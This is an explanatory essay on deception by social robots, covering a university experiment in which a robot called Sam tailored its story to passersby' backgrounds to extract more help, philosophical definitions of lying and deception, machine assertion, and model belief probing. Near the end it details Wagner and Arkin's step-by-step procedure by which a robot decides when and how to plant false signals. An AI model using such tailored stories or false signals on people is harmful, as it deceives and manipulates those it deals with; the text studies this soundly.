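# Deception by social robots: what counts as a lie, and when a changed story deceives

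## A robot that changed its story, and the terms for judging it

A social robot interacts with people through speech, gesture, gaze or displayed emotion. Some greet customers with a smiling face, some keep people with dementia company, and some stop strangers in public places to ask them for something. All of them can leave people with false beliefs about the world or about the robot itself, such as that it is glad to see them or that it has stopped watching them. Roboticists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about which of these false beliefs amount to deception, who is responsible when a robot deceives someone, and when such deception is wrong.

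Scholars disagree about whether a robot's show of feeling is deceptive. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025), by computer scientists and legal scholars at the University of Manitoba, calls social robots "fundamentally deceptive" because a robot's smile or steady gaze suggests a friendliness or an attention that the machine lacks. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* holds that a robot's show of feeling is in most cases not deception. Much of the disagreement is about what "deception" means, so a person judging a real case needs the definitions first. An experiment from the same university is a good test for them because the people who ran it came to doubt what they had done.

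### Sam and the passersby

Elaheh Sanoubari ran the experiment for her master's thesis in computer science, *A Machiavellian robot in the wild* (2018). Robots were moving into airports, shopping malls, museums and hospitals, and earlier work suggested that people think better of a robot that uses language suited to their culture. Sanoubari wanted to know whether a robot could exploit knowledge of people's culture to get more help from them.

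She and her supervisor, James Young, also offered the procedure to other laboratories as a template. *Hi human, can we talk?* (Sanoubari and Young, 2018) describes a "cold call" in which the robot approaches an unsuspecting person, tries to start a conversation and eventually asks for help with a task. The researchers time how long the person keeps helping. Another team can change one thing in the robot's behaviour, run the study again and see whether the time changes.

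*Good Robot Design or Machiavellian?* (Sanoubari, Seo and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with a robot named Sam, which learned a minimal amount about a passerby's background and adapted its story and text to it. The experiment compared passersby who met a Sam that matched their culture with those who met a Sam that did not. The adaptation required no complex technology. Berzuk, Young and colleagues describe a robot that switched between fixed scripts, each suited to a cultural background.

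People helped Sam for significantly longer when it matched their background. Berzuk and colleagues put the difference at nearly 30 percent. Sanoubari compared a matching robot with a mismatching one, so the match may have increased the time people gave, the mismatch may have reduced it, or both. When Berzuk and colleagues write that people gave more time than they would have without the adaptation, they seem to be comparing the matching robot with a neutral one, but the thesis abstract mentions no neutral robot.

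A second limit matters more for a verdict of deception. Minutes of help measure the robot's influence, but not what the passersby believed. Someone may help longer because a familiar story is pleasant to hear, while understanding that a machine is reading from a script, or because the story has convinced them that Sam has a tie to the place they come from, and the time recorded could be the same in both cases. The abstracts of the paper and the thesis also don't give the wording of the scripts, the number of passersby or the statistical test, and without the wording nobody could judge whether any particular sentence of Sam's was deceptive. The abstracts support a narrower set of facts: the story varied with the listener, the variation was based on something the robot had learned about the listener, and the matched listeners worked longer.

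The experimenters first counted this as a success. The thesis presents it as a contribution to the design of adaptive robots, though Sanoubari already calls the adaptation ethically questionable there because it can happen without the person's explicit knowledge. The conference paper made this doubt central. In it, Sanoubari and colleagues wrote that their robot had "effectively deceived people (changed its story and text)" to get more work from them. They were also uneasy that the passerby got little direct benefit from the adaptation, while the robot stood to gain free labour. The template had used the same minutes to measure "engagement".

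They asked their colleagues whether this was good robot design or manipulation, and where the line runs between social techniques that improve an interaction and those that take advantage of someone. Young returned to the subject two years later in *Science Robotics*, warning in *Danger! This robot may be trying to manipulate you* (2021) that humanlike design can make robots dangerously persuasive.

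The question as they posed it contains two charges, manipulation and deception, and one can be true without the other. Manipulation influences a person's choice, sometimes with nothing but true statements and well-chosen flattery, while deception concerns what the person believes. People change their stories to suit their listeners all the time, often without anyone ending up believing anything false, but the paper's short parenthesis treats a change of story as deception in itself. Whether Sam's change was deceptive depends on what deception is and how it differs from lying.

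### What makes a statement a lie

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2015), James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the usual philosophical definition of lying. To lie is to make a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending that person to believe it is true. This definition has four conditions, which are easiest to see in a human case close to Sam's. A street fundraiser wants a passerby from Porto to stay and fill in a form, so he tells her that his charity's shelter in Porto is full.

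The first condition is that he makes a statement. If he only holds up a photograph of a crowded dormitory, he may well give her the wrong idea, but he has stated nothing and so has not lied.

He must also believe that the statement is false. If he says the shelter is full because he thinks it is, but it has emptied, he has made an honest mistake. Suppose instead that he thinks there are plenty of beds, says there are none, and turns out to be right because a coach party arrived that evening. On Mahon's formulation he has still lied, because he believed his statement was false. Some philosophers, including Thomas Carson, also require the statement to be false.

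The third condition is that he must address the statement to someone. A sentence he mutters to himself while practising his pitch does not count, even if a stranger overhears it.

Finally, he must intend her to believe what he states. This separates lies from jokes, irony and lines in a play. He need not succeed. If she has just come from Porto and knows that the shelter is half empty, he has still lied to her, even though she is not deceived.

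The fourth condition, an intention to deceive, is disputed. Carson, in *Lying and Deception* (2010), challenges it with cases in which a speaker says something he believes is false to people he knows will not believe him. In one case, a student has cheated in an exam and knows that the dean knows it. But the dean usually punishes only those who confess, so the student says he did not cheat, though he has no hope of changing the dean's mind and does not need to. Carson thinks most people would still call this a lie, and if they are right, lying does not require an intention to deceive. On his account, a liar instead warrants, or guarantees, the truth of something he believes is untrue, in a setting where his words invite others to rely on them.

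Don Fallis reaches a similar result with a different argument in *What Is Lying?* (2009). He builds on the philosopher of language Paul Grice, who described the unspoken rules people follow in conversation, including the rule against saying what one believes to be false. For Fallis, to lie is to state something one believes false while believing that this rule is in force. The student in the dean's office is therefore lying, because he believes the rule applies there, but an actor on stage is not, because he believes it is suspended during the play.

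Those who think lying requires an intention to deceive have two replies. They can deny that the student lies and argue that a falsehood that deceives nobody, and isn't meant to, is some other kind of offence, such as defiance. But this goes against the ordinary use of the word "lie". They can also look for someone the student hopes to mislead, perhaps a parent or whoever reads the file next year. This works for some versions of the story, but Carson can rewrite the story so that there is no such person.

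The choice of definition determines how much we must establish about a robot, or the people behind it, before we can say that it lied. The usual definition requires the speaker to believe the statement is false and to intend that the listener believe it. Carson drops the intention to deceive but requires someone to guarantee that the statement is true, and it is far from clear that a robot running a script can guarantee anything. Fallis requires the speaker to have a view about which conversational rules apply. All three definitions require the speaker to believe the statement is false, so dropping the intention to deceive does not by itself make it easy to show that a robot lied.

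### Misleading, and deceiving without words

A speaker can create a false belief without saying anything he believes to be false. Jennifer Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) includes an example in which a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him the day before, when he was well, but knows that he has since died. If the doctor answers that she saw him yesterday and he was fine, her answer is true, but the woman will believe that her son is alive. The doctor has misled her without lying, because the falsehood is in what the woman concludes and not in what the doctor said.

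Saul doubts that the doctor has done something better than lie, though many people feel otherwise. She argues that misleading someone with a truth is generally no better than lying when the aim and the result are the same, although the distinction may carry some weight in particular settings, such as a courtroom where each side has the task of testing the other's words. Her argument matters for anyone who examines a robot's script line by line, because a script whose sentences are all true may still do as much harm as a false one.

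Danaher takes several terms for kinds of deception from Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who wrote on deceptive robots in 2017. Paltering is distracting someone with an irrelevant truth. Bullshitting is talking with reckless disregard for whether one's words are true, and pandering is bullshitting to flatter a particular audience. Pandering is a useful term for judging Sam's case because its definition includes the audience. It is also hard to place under the usual definition of lying, because a panderer has not checked whether his words are true and so need not believe they are false.

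Deception is broader than any of these. In its plainest sense, to deceive someone is to cause them to hold a false belief, whether by words or by other means. Deception in this sense therefore requires that someone end up believing something false, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. Philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional. Mahon gives a traditional definition that requires intention, and notes that others allow for deceiving by accident or mistake. Danaher favors the wider definition for robots and cites the biologist Robert Trivers, who complained that counting only conscious lies misses the much larger class of unconscious deception.

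With robots there is a special reason to avoid building intention into the definition. One of the things about which critics accuse robots of deceiving people is whether they have intentions, beliefs and desires in the first place. A judge who had to establish the robot's intention before finding deception would have to settle that argument before hearing the complaint. Danaher therefore proposes a definition for robots alone. A robot deceives when

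- it uses a signal, which can be a speech act or a humanlike cue such as a glance;
- the use violates the expectations that people normally attach to such a signal, most often because the signal is false or misleading;
- the violation serves some ulterior end, which may belong to the robot or to a third party.

The second and third parts develop the account by Isaac and Bridewell, who start from the standing norms of a conversation. Suppose a friend asks what you thought of her poem, and you say that she must have put a lot of work into it. On their view this evasion is not deception, because it stays within what people expect of polite talk. On the plainer definition it might be, if she goes home believing that you admired the poem. Danaher's three conditions don't require anyone to end up with a false belief, so a robot whose false signal fools no one could still meet all of them, though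 it would not deceive on the plainer definition. The plainer definition has the advantage that a judge can apply it by asking people what they believed. Danaher's depends on what the person was entitled to expect and whose purpose the signal served, which a survey of beliefs would miss.

Danaher added humanlike cues to the first part because Isaac and Bridewell had dealt only with speech, and much of what troubles people about social robots does not involve speech. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, define anthropomorphic deception as misleading users towards humanlike affordances, which means leading them to believe that the machine offers what a person would offer. The designer can do this before the robot speaks. According to *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a research review, false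 beliefs in dementia care often arise from particular combinations of design cues that make one another more realistic. Large eyes, a rounded face, soft fur and a pet's cry can together lead a person to believe that the robot in her lap is alive, but they are not a lie because they do not state anything.

Danaher then sorts robot deception by what the false signal is about.

- In external state deception, the signal concerns something in the world outside the robot. A diagnostic robot that gives a patient a misleading picture of his health, to tempt him into treatment he does not need, is an example.
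- In superficial state deception, the robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks. A robot may turn its eyes towards someone and be unable to see anything with them, or whimper as if in pain.
- In hidden state deception, the robot uses a signal to conceal a capacity or inner state that it has. The standard example, which Danaher takes from Margot Kaminski and her co-authors, is a robot that looks away from a person while a concealed camera goes on recording.

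Any of these can occur without the others. For example, the robot that looks away may have eyes that work, and the one with blind eyes may be hiding nothing. Critics have often treated the last two as one problem, "dishonest anthropomorphism". Danaher considers this a mistake because he thinks hiding a capacity is far more serious than displaying one the robot lacks.

Sam does not fit neatly under any one of them. A false story about the world would be external state deception, while a story about the teller might suggest a background or an attachment that no robot has. Sam also left out that it had learned something about the passerby and chosen its words accordingly, and she had no way of telling. This resembles the hidden camera, but Danaher's definition requires a signal that conceals the capacity, and keeping quiet about a capacity is not obviously a signal.

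### The questions in a case

Someone who has to decide whether a robot such as Sam lied to people or deceived them can take the questions in this order.

1. Did the robot assert anything? Without an assertion there is no lie, and a fixed script may be closer to a recorded announcement or a performance than to a statement for which a speaker can be held to account.
2. What did the robot believe and intend? If it is not the sort of thing that believes or intends, the judge has to decide whether the designer who wrote the script or the deployer who put the robot in front of the public supplies the missing state of mind.
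3. Did the robot's appearance or manner mislead anyone, whatever its words were?
4. If the story differed from one listener to the next, did the difference deceive? Two versions of a story can both be true, and a single false version told to everybody is no more honest for being the same each time.
5. Did the deceived person benefit, and did that person agree to it? Sam's passersby gained little, and the study template relied mainly on an explanation after the event.
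6. How do people judge a robot that behaves like this, and what do they do once they find out?
7. Does a law or a technical standard forbid it? Legal definitions need not follow the philosophers', and conduct that is no lie on Mahon's definition may still be unlawful.

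## Deciding whether the robot asserted anything

Mahon, Carson and Fallis all think that a liar has to state something, though they disagree about much else. A robot's false sentence is therefore a lie only if the robot or a person behind it asserted it. Three invented sentences, all of them supposed false, help to test theories of when a sentence is asserted. A loudspeaker at a railway station plays a recording: "The train to Braga leaves from platform 2." A robot in a shopping mall, following a fixed script as Sam did, tells a passerby, "I come from Porto." A household robot runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, and tells its owner at bedtime, "I've locked the front door."

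All three look like assertions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion separates the surface properties by which competent speakers recognise an assertion, such as its grammatical form, from the deep properties that make it one. People often use the form of an assertion without asserting anything. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, mention someone who says that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad to test a microphone. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, add someone who promises to visit while talking in his sleep. Philosophers disagree about what is missing in such cases, and much of their disagreement about machines follows from that.

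### Whether anyone can hold a machine to account

A person who asserts something becomes answerable for it. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays and she finds it shut, she has grounds to complain to you, but a stranger who did not hear you does not. In a forthcoming book chapter, *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr calls such obligations "directed" because the speaker owes the truth to the person addressed.

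Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn (2025) build on this idea in *AI assertion*, setting two requirements for a machine to assert something. Its output must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that the output's job is to tell people how things are, and the people who deal with the machine must be able to sanction it. They argue that a language model fails the first requirement if its developers have trained it only to continue text. Further training for correctness may give it a descriptive function, but they think it still fails the second requirement.

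As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, a speaker can be sanctioned only if listeners keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to the fact that they do, and losing credibility is bad for it. People can learn how far to trust a given chatbot, and some chatbots may be sensitive to this because human ratings shape their answers during training. The third condition is harder to meet. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The complaints change how it behaves but don't punish it, because nothing is good or bad for a thermometer. They suggest that for a loss of credibility to be bad for a machine, the machine would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to think that either is true of current chatbots.

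The requirement of harm may be too strict. Williams and Bayne point out that losing credibility isn't clearly bad for a toddler either, yet a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day seems to be telling us something. They call her a proto-asserter, meaning that she has some of the abilities that assertion involves and has others only in part, much as a child who manages a few unsteady steps is on the way to walking. They also class chatbots as proto-asserters, though with a different mix of abilities. A chatbot can defend what it has told someone, explain it and withdraw it when corrected, but its grasp of what other people think is brittle.

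Green and Michel had already questioned whether anyone can perform a speech act to some degree. They argue that a person has either made a promise or not, and that the same goes for assertions and bets. The example of the toddler is a good reply, since it would be odd to look for the day on which she made her first full assertion. But if assertion comes in degrees, lying presumably does too, and a judge who has to decide whether a robot lied will learn only that it partly did.

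In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2018), Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller are more willing to credit machines with assertion. They ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn the same thing from it in the same way. They call the computer's version quasi-assertion, meaning a kind of assertion that differs from the human kind. They say, among other differences, that machine assertion is never playful and that a machine can't easily switch to a context it wasn't programmed for. Language models have since narrowed both differences.

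Green and Michel object that this argument assumes that whatever does the job of an assertion is an assertion, which anyone who thinks assertion requires intentions will deny. Freiman and Miller's concept of quasi-assertion also suits the question of when people can learn from machines, but it wasn't designed to identify dishonest ones. On their definition, a machine's output counts as quasi-assertion only if it conforms to a standard of truth or evidence like the one that governs human testimony. Read strictly, this excludes a line that someone wrote without caring whether it was true.

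### Whether the speech belongs to the people behind the machine

Philip Nickel starts from the same worry about accountability but draws a different conclusion. In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) argues that it would be absurd to hold a computer responsible for an assertion, because it cannot vouch for its own reliability. He suggests that the machine can supply the content and form of the words, while their force, which makes them a statement or a promise, can come from the person or company that deployed it. That person or company is then responsible for the words.

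Nickel compares the machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She chooses the brand and does the talking, but anyone who wants to know why the family bought that flour should ask her father. Nickel admits that this arrangement can leave nobody responsible for what the machine said. For example, an airline whose ticketing system quotes yesterday's lower prices may claim, perhaps successfully, that the sale doesn't bind it because the system did not express the airline's intentions. Nickel expects legal and institutional rules to settle part of this problem.

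Nickel's account also answers an older objection. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine cannot really assert anything because it cannot be insincere. Its internal state leads directly to its printout, so a false printout is a malfunction and not an attempt to mislead. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a car's navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. This system gives false information by design, not because it has malfunctioned. Williams could reply that the insincerity is the engineers' own, but that does little to weaken Nickel's account, because his division of roles already assigns responsibility to people.

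Green and Michel work out when someone can speak for another in this way. A clerk at the Missouri tax office writes to tell a taxpayer that she owes $198. The clerk needn't have any elaborate intentions about the taxpayer's state of mind. He asserts the debt on the state's behalf because the state has authorised him and he claims only what it is already committed to claiming. If he has invented the figures, he has lied on the state's behalf.

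Green and Michel then compare two police machines. Traffic I is a set of cameras that sends speeding drivers a standard letter. They doubt that it asserts anything, because it only conveys information and has no objectives of its own. RobotCop is an imagined patrol robot that questions drivers and decides between a warning and a fine. They argue that it would assert things on the police department's behalf. If its designers programmed it to insist, in a quarter of disputed cases, that its radar had caught the driver, whether or not this was true, Green and Michel would call that lying. They knew of no machine like RobotCop when they wrote.

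Williams and Bayne think that this approach leaves out the cases that matter most to them. When a general-purpose chatbot answers a question, no one has written or seen the answer, so it is hard to say whom the chatbot speaks for. They also borrow a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a conduit and asserts nothing. A spokesman who is free to choose his words does assert what his employer believes, but he needs an ordinary speaker's abilities to do so. A chatbot seems to be more than a conduit, but whether it has a spokesman's abilities is the original question.

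Löhr calls the result a "speech act responsibility gap". The listener looks for someone who owes her the truth, but the machine seems incapable of owing it and nobody else seems to have taken on the obligation. Löhr concludes that we must either deny that such machines speak or extend our idea of responsibility to include them, and prefers the second option. That would let the listener direct her complaint at the machine, though it is less clear what she could get from a chatbot that its maker could not better provide.

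### The announcement, the script and the locked door

The station announcement is the easiest case. Freiman and Miller would say that the machine asserts it in its own way. Nickel treats a playback device as only a medium, and Green and Michel think that a recording preserves a person's speech act without performing one. Their view needs a small amendment here, because the voice artist who recorded the sentence asserted nothing about tonight's train. The railway asserts it by playing the recording, or by setting up a system that plays it automatically and inviting passengers to rely on it. If the staff know that the announced platform is wrong, the railway is lying.

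Whether the robot asserts anything when it says "I come from Porto" is harder to decide than it looks, because the robot adds almost nothing to its script. Nickel denies authorship even to a drive-through sign that tells each driver which number customer he is, although the message changes with every car. A robot that picks one of several scripts to suit the listener does only a little more than the sign. It could not meet the test of sanctions, and it has little claim to be a proto-asserter, because if the passerby asks which part of Porto it means, it goes on to the next line of its script.

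The sentence therefore belongs to whoever wrote it and sent the robot out. The word "I" obscures this, since the researcher isn't claiming that she comes from Porto. But if she had stood beside the robot and told the passerby, "This robot comes from Porto," she would plainly have been making an assertion, and a true one if a workshop there had built the robot. Having the robot say the line doesn't obviously change what she has told the passerby. Her best defence is that she never meant the line as a statement, because it belonged to a character.

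No person wrote the sentence "I've locked the front door", and the theories disagree about whether the robot asserted it. On Butlin and Viebahn's test, the robot has asserted nothing, because it has nothing to lose by being wrong. On Williams and Bayne's view, it is probably a proto-asserter. Nickel would treat the robot as a source of the message if it usually responds to evidence, such as a reading from a sensor on the lock, and would hold the company responsible. Green and Michel would ask whether the robot represents the door as locked, treats this as a fact about the world and draws the right inferences from it, such as that the door is not open. They would also ask whether the report falls within the company's commitments.

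A judge can investigate whether a person or body endorsed what the robot said. A manufacturer that advertises a robot as able to lock up and report back has endorsed such reports in advance, much as a police department endorses the fines its machines issue. Williams and Bayne concede that the person or body behind the speech is easier to find in cases like this. But if the same robot volunteers that the neighbours are away for the week, perhaps nobody has endorsed that statement.

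Two recent papers bear on a robot with no connection to the lock. *The Polite Liar* (2025) considers a language model that gives the time of a meeting without access to anyone's calendar. The paper treats this as an assertion, because to assert something is to present oneself as in a position to know it. By the same reasoning, a robot that says the door is locked, but has no sensor to detect this, has made an assertion without grounds. Whether it is indifferent to the truth is a separate question about its state of mind. In speech act theory, a promise is defective if the speaker cannot keep it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies this rule to language-model agents, whose abilities depend on how they are deployed. A robot that isn't connected to the lock would make a defective promise if it said "I'll lock up at ten."

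In the talk *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, the philosopher Neri Marsili argues that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, and that this explains why people feel both that language models assert things and that they don't. This is probably right as a description of the dispute over whether machines assert things. Someone with a case to decide can make progress without settling that dispute, by asking whether a person or company put the sentence forward as true, or set up the machine so that people would take its sentences that way. If so, there is an assertion and someone to answer for it. If not, a charge of lying depends on the most contested claim in the debate, that the machine itself asserts things.

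### When the words are a performance

An actor who says on stage that he knew Yorick isn't lying, and the people behind a robot can defend its lines in the same way. The philosopher Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, would extend this defence to all existing chatbots. Mallory argues that chatbots' words have no literal meaning, because the main theories of meaning require a speaker to have intentions or follow conventions, and chatbots do neither. On this account, people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe in which the words mean something. Mallory borrows the idea from Kendall Walton, a philosopher of art, who calls an object a prop if it settles what the players are to imagine, as a banana can when it stands for Brutus's dagger, whatever the farmer grew it for.

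Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought his program had induced delusional thinking. Mallory disagrees, and argues that a person can rationally imagine that a machine understands her while believing that it doesn't. Imagining and believing differ in how they respond to evidence and how they connect with what else she wants and does. Mallory accepts that some people who talk to chatbots are deluded.

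If this theory is right, no chatbot has ever lied. Williams and Bayne object that it treats chatbots like calculators, when the two differ in more than appearance. The theory also gives the household robot a weaker defence against a charge of deception than it seems to. Mallory stresses that people use make-believe to learn about real things. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone lies in the arch of the Italian boot imagines a boot and learns where a real town is. The robot's owner may likewise be imagining a speaker, but she still forms a belief about her actual front door.

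An actor's false lines are not lies only if his audience knows it is watching a play and he can count on their knowing it. They must also roughly agree on where the play stops. If he breaks off to warn them of smoke in the foyer, he is making an assertion, and being in costume does not excuse him if there is no smoke. In a theatre, the stage and the tickets establish this shared understanding. With a language model, a request for a short story can establish it. If an owner asks her robot to talk like a pirate, it is not lying when it describes its years at sea. But if it tells her in the same voice that the door is locked, it is making an assertion, because she has not agreed to pretend about that.

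A designer may sincerely but mistakenly think that everyone takes her robot for a performer. On Fallis's account she has not lied, because lying depends on what the speaker believes about the rules in force. But a listener who believed the robot still has a false belief, so this defence does not answer the charge of deception. Nor can the designer make the robot's words fiction simply by deciding that it is a character. On Walton's theory an object is a prop because of how people use it, so the listener must also take part in the make-believe.

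In a cold call, the researchers explain themselves only afterwards, so a passerby has had no chance to agree to a game. She can see that the robot is a machine, so she is unlikely to believe that it grew up in Porto, and on that point she and the researchers understand each other. But she may well believe that a team from Porto built it, and the encounter may not correct her. The robot is also asking her for real help. Unlike Weizenbaum's secretary, she does not know what she is talking to or who made it.

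Small children are good at make-believe, but in a game with a doll the child usually decides who the doll is, whereas a robot's story is written in advance by adults. To take that story as pretence, the child has to work out that those adults don't mean it, which requires some understanding of what other people are thinking. Williams and Bayne note that this ability changes radically between infancy and the start of school, and that researchers still dispute how much of it very young children have. So a designer can't count on a three-year-old to recognise the pretence, even when an older child plainly does.

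A person with dementia may know that a robot is a machine and later forget. Suppose a care-home robot tells a resident it missed him. On Monday his daughter reminds him that it is a machine, and he laughs and plays along. On Wednesday he gives up his walk so as not to leave it alone. Mallory's distinction is useful here because by Wednesday he is acting on the idea that the robot misses him, outside any game. Staff who want to rely on the defence would have to check what he understands when the robot speaks, not just whether someone once told him it is a machine.

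### If nobody asserted anything

An utterance that asserts nothing is not a lie, though experiments by Markus Kneer, cited by Green and Michel, suggest that people will call it one. If the mall robot was only a conduit, it did not lie, but the person who wrote its lines may still have lied. The charge of lying fails altogether only if no person put the sentence forward as true either, because it was a line in a performance or because a language model produced it and nobody had endorsed reports of that kind.

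A robot that asserted nothing can still be accused of deception, because deception doesn't require an assertion. If the owner goes to bed wrongly believing that her door is locked because the robot told her so, the robot's words caused her false belief, even if Butlin and Viebahn are right that it asserted nothing. Philosophers who think that deception must be intentional will ask who intended her to believe it.

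## Deciding what the robot believed and intended, and whose intention counts

Suppose the owner of the household robot comes downstairs in the morning and finds her front door unlocked. Whether the robot lied depends on what it believed about the door, if it believed anything, while under the traditional definition of deception, whether it deceived her depends on what it intended her to believe. A judge could try to establish that the robot has real beliefs and intentions, or just test whether it behaves as if it had them. The judge could instead look at the beliefs and intentions of the people who built the robot or put it to use, or set aside what the robot and those people believed and intended and consider only what happened to the owner's beliefs.

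### Whether a robot has beliefs at all

The simplest approach takes "believe" and "intend" to mean the same for a robot as for a person. Saying that a robot lied then has its usual meaning, including the blame. A robot that follows a fixed script clearly doesn't meet this standard. Its program contains "I come from Porto" as a string of letters, and nothing else in the program concerns where the robot comes from.

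Language models are a harder case. Thormann's draft paper *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (2026) describes two arguments for crediting them with beliefs. One starts from behaviour. Saying that a man thinks it will rain explains why he takes an umbrella better than a description of his neurons would, and some philosophers argue that beliefs likewise explain a language model's answers better than its internal arithmetic does. But these answers are often unstable in ways that are hard to reconcile with settled belief, and the model may instead be repeating patterns from its training text or playing a part. If it is playing a part, the beliefs belong to the character. For example, a robot may say "I've locked the front door" at bedtime because a helpful robot in a story would say that.

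The other line of argument looks inside the model. Researchers feed it statements, some true and some false, and record the activity in its intermediate layers. They then train a second, simpler program, called a probe, to predict from this activity whether each statement was true. If the probe succeeds, the pattern of activity is a candidate for a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), whose criteria Thormann reviews, require that

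- the pattern be accurate on subjects the model answers competently;
- the patterns not contradict one another;
- similar patterns represent truth across many subjects;
- the model use the pattern in producing its answers.

The last requirement rules out a pattern that matches the truth but does not affect the model's output. Researchers look for intentions in a similar way, by finding activity that appears when a prompt gives the model a reason to lie. Some experiments suggest that the lying depends on this activity, but philosophers dispute whether it counts as an intention.

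Even a judge who agreed that language models have beliefs would still have to find out what this robot believed about this door. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, points out that we can do this with people because we have an inborn sense of other minds, our own minds to compare with, and thousands of years of shared experience, and that we have none of these with machines. He thinks researchers are making progress on reading a model's beliefs, but that desires and intentions look significantly harder. Judges will decide very few cases if they wait for these questions to be settled.

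### Testing what the robot would have done otherwise

A functional test avoids the dispute by treating a belief or an intention as whatever plays a certain part in a system's choices. Ward and colleagues take this approach in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Their definition, as Tarsney quotes it, is that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. They state it using structural causal games, which are models of who chooses what, what each chooser knows and what results. Changing one fact in such a model shows what a chooser would then have done, and Ward and colleagues define belief and intention through such comparisons.

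Roughly, a robot believes a statement if it acts as it would if it had observed that the statement was true, and would act differently if it had observed that the statement was false. Suppose the robot in the shopping mall tells a passerby it comes from Porto, but gives Osaka as its place of manufacture when it orders a new wheel. If its records had listed Porto, it would have put Porto on the order. By this test, it believes that it comes from Osaka and does not believe what it told the passerby.

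Ward and colleagues' definition requires only that the deceiver not believe the statement, while Mahon's traditional definition requires the deceiver to know or believe that it is false. A robot with no record of its origins, and no task that depends on them, could therefore make a statement about them that meets Ward and colleagues' definition but not Mahon's.

Whether a robot intended a result depends on why it made its choice. It intended the result if another choice would have served it just as well had that result been guaranteed anyway. In an invented example, a robot asks passersby for help and picks whichever story gets it the most minutes of help. A story that matches the listener's background gets 13 minutes on average, and a neutral story gets 10. Listeners who hear the matched story falsely believe that the robot's makers share their background. Now suppose that listeners would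 also believe this after hearing the neutral story.

| Invented case | Matched story | Neutral story |
|---|---|---|
| Only the matched story produces the false belief | 13 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Both stories produce it, and the belief is what keeps people helping | 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Both stories produce it, but something else keeps people helping | 13 minutes | 10 minutes |

If the neutral story would get 13 minutes of help once it also produced the false belief, the matched story would have no advantage left, so the false belief was the robot's aim. If the neutral story would still get 10, the robot would choose the matched story anyway, perhaps because people enjoy hearing about places they know, and the false belief was a side effect. If it would get 12, the belief accounts for most of the extra help but not all, and the judge has to suppose that the neutral story produced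 the enjoyment too. If it would then get 13, both the belief and the enjoyment were part of the aim.

A judge could approximate this comparison with a second experiment, in which a sign beside the robot gives every passerby the false belief before either story begins. This experiment would itself deceive people, and it would show only what kept them helping. To infer an intention, the judge also has to know that someone or something chose the story to get more minutes of help. The invented robot did, but nothing suggests that Sam compared how long each of its scripts kept people helping, so in Sam's case the judge has to apply the test to the researchers.

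Thormann proposes two states that require even less of a machine, "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", where the "g" stands for "generalized". A system has a g-belief that something is so and a g-desire for some result if the two states together cause behaviour that tends to bring about the result when the g-belief is true. Changing either state must also change what the system does. A table has neither state, because its four legs keep it steady so that people can sit at it, but it cannot do anything else if circumstances change. A thermostat has both, because a different reading or a different target makes it behave differently, although its g-beliefs and g-desires concern only temperature.

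On this account, even Sam may have had a g-belief about where the passerby came from and a g-desire that its story match, since the experimenters could run it with a matching or a mismatching story. But neither state is about what the passerby would believe, and a robot with no state about its listener's beliefs cannot be trying to produce a false one. Thermostats and language models both pass Thormann's test, so a judge also needs a way to describe how they differ. In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) requires that a deceiver at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Dung then compares the systems that can do this on five scales: skill, learning, inclination to deceive, explicitness and awareness of the situation.

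### Robots that calculate when a false signal pays

Researchers have also built robots that choose a false signal because of what it will make someone else think. Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Acting Deceptively*, gave a robot a procedure for deciding when and how to deceive. In their running example, a valuable robot is on a military base that enemy soldiers are about to overrun. It can hide in one of three corridors, and a soldier has time to search only one.

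The robot represents the situation as a table of payoffs. Each cell gives both sides' payoffs for one combination of choices, such as the robot hiding on the left while the soldier searches the centre. If the soldier finds the robot, he gains 10 and the robot loses 10, and if he misses it, he loses 10 and the robot gains 10.

1. The robot calculates from the table how much its own result depends on the soldier's choice and how far their interests agree. It goes on only if it depends on him heavily and their interests conflict.
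2. It finds the choice by the soldier that would hurt it most, which is searching the corridor where it plans to hide. It then draws up a second table, showing the payoffs as it would like the soldier to see them, with that corridor looking worse and the others better.
3. It goes through the false signals it could give, such as a trail of muddy tracks to the centre corridor. For each one it predicts how the soldier's expectations would change, and it picks the signal that brings them closest to the second table.
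4. It gives the signal and hides.

Wagner and Arkin say that a situation that passes the first step "warrants" deception, by which they mean that deception would benefit the deceiver, not that it would be right. They tried this step on 1,000 tables filled with random numbers. The conditions were met in 19.1 percent of the tables, and a simulated robot that deceived in those cases did significantly better overall than one that never deceived. Their cutoffs are open to question. A purely competitive game, in which one side gains what the other loses, scores 0.5 for dependence, below their cutoff of 0.66, but they list it among the situations that warrant deception.

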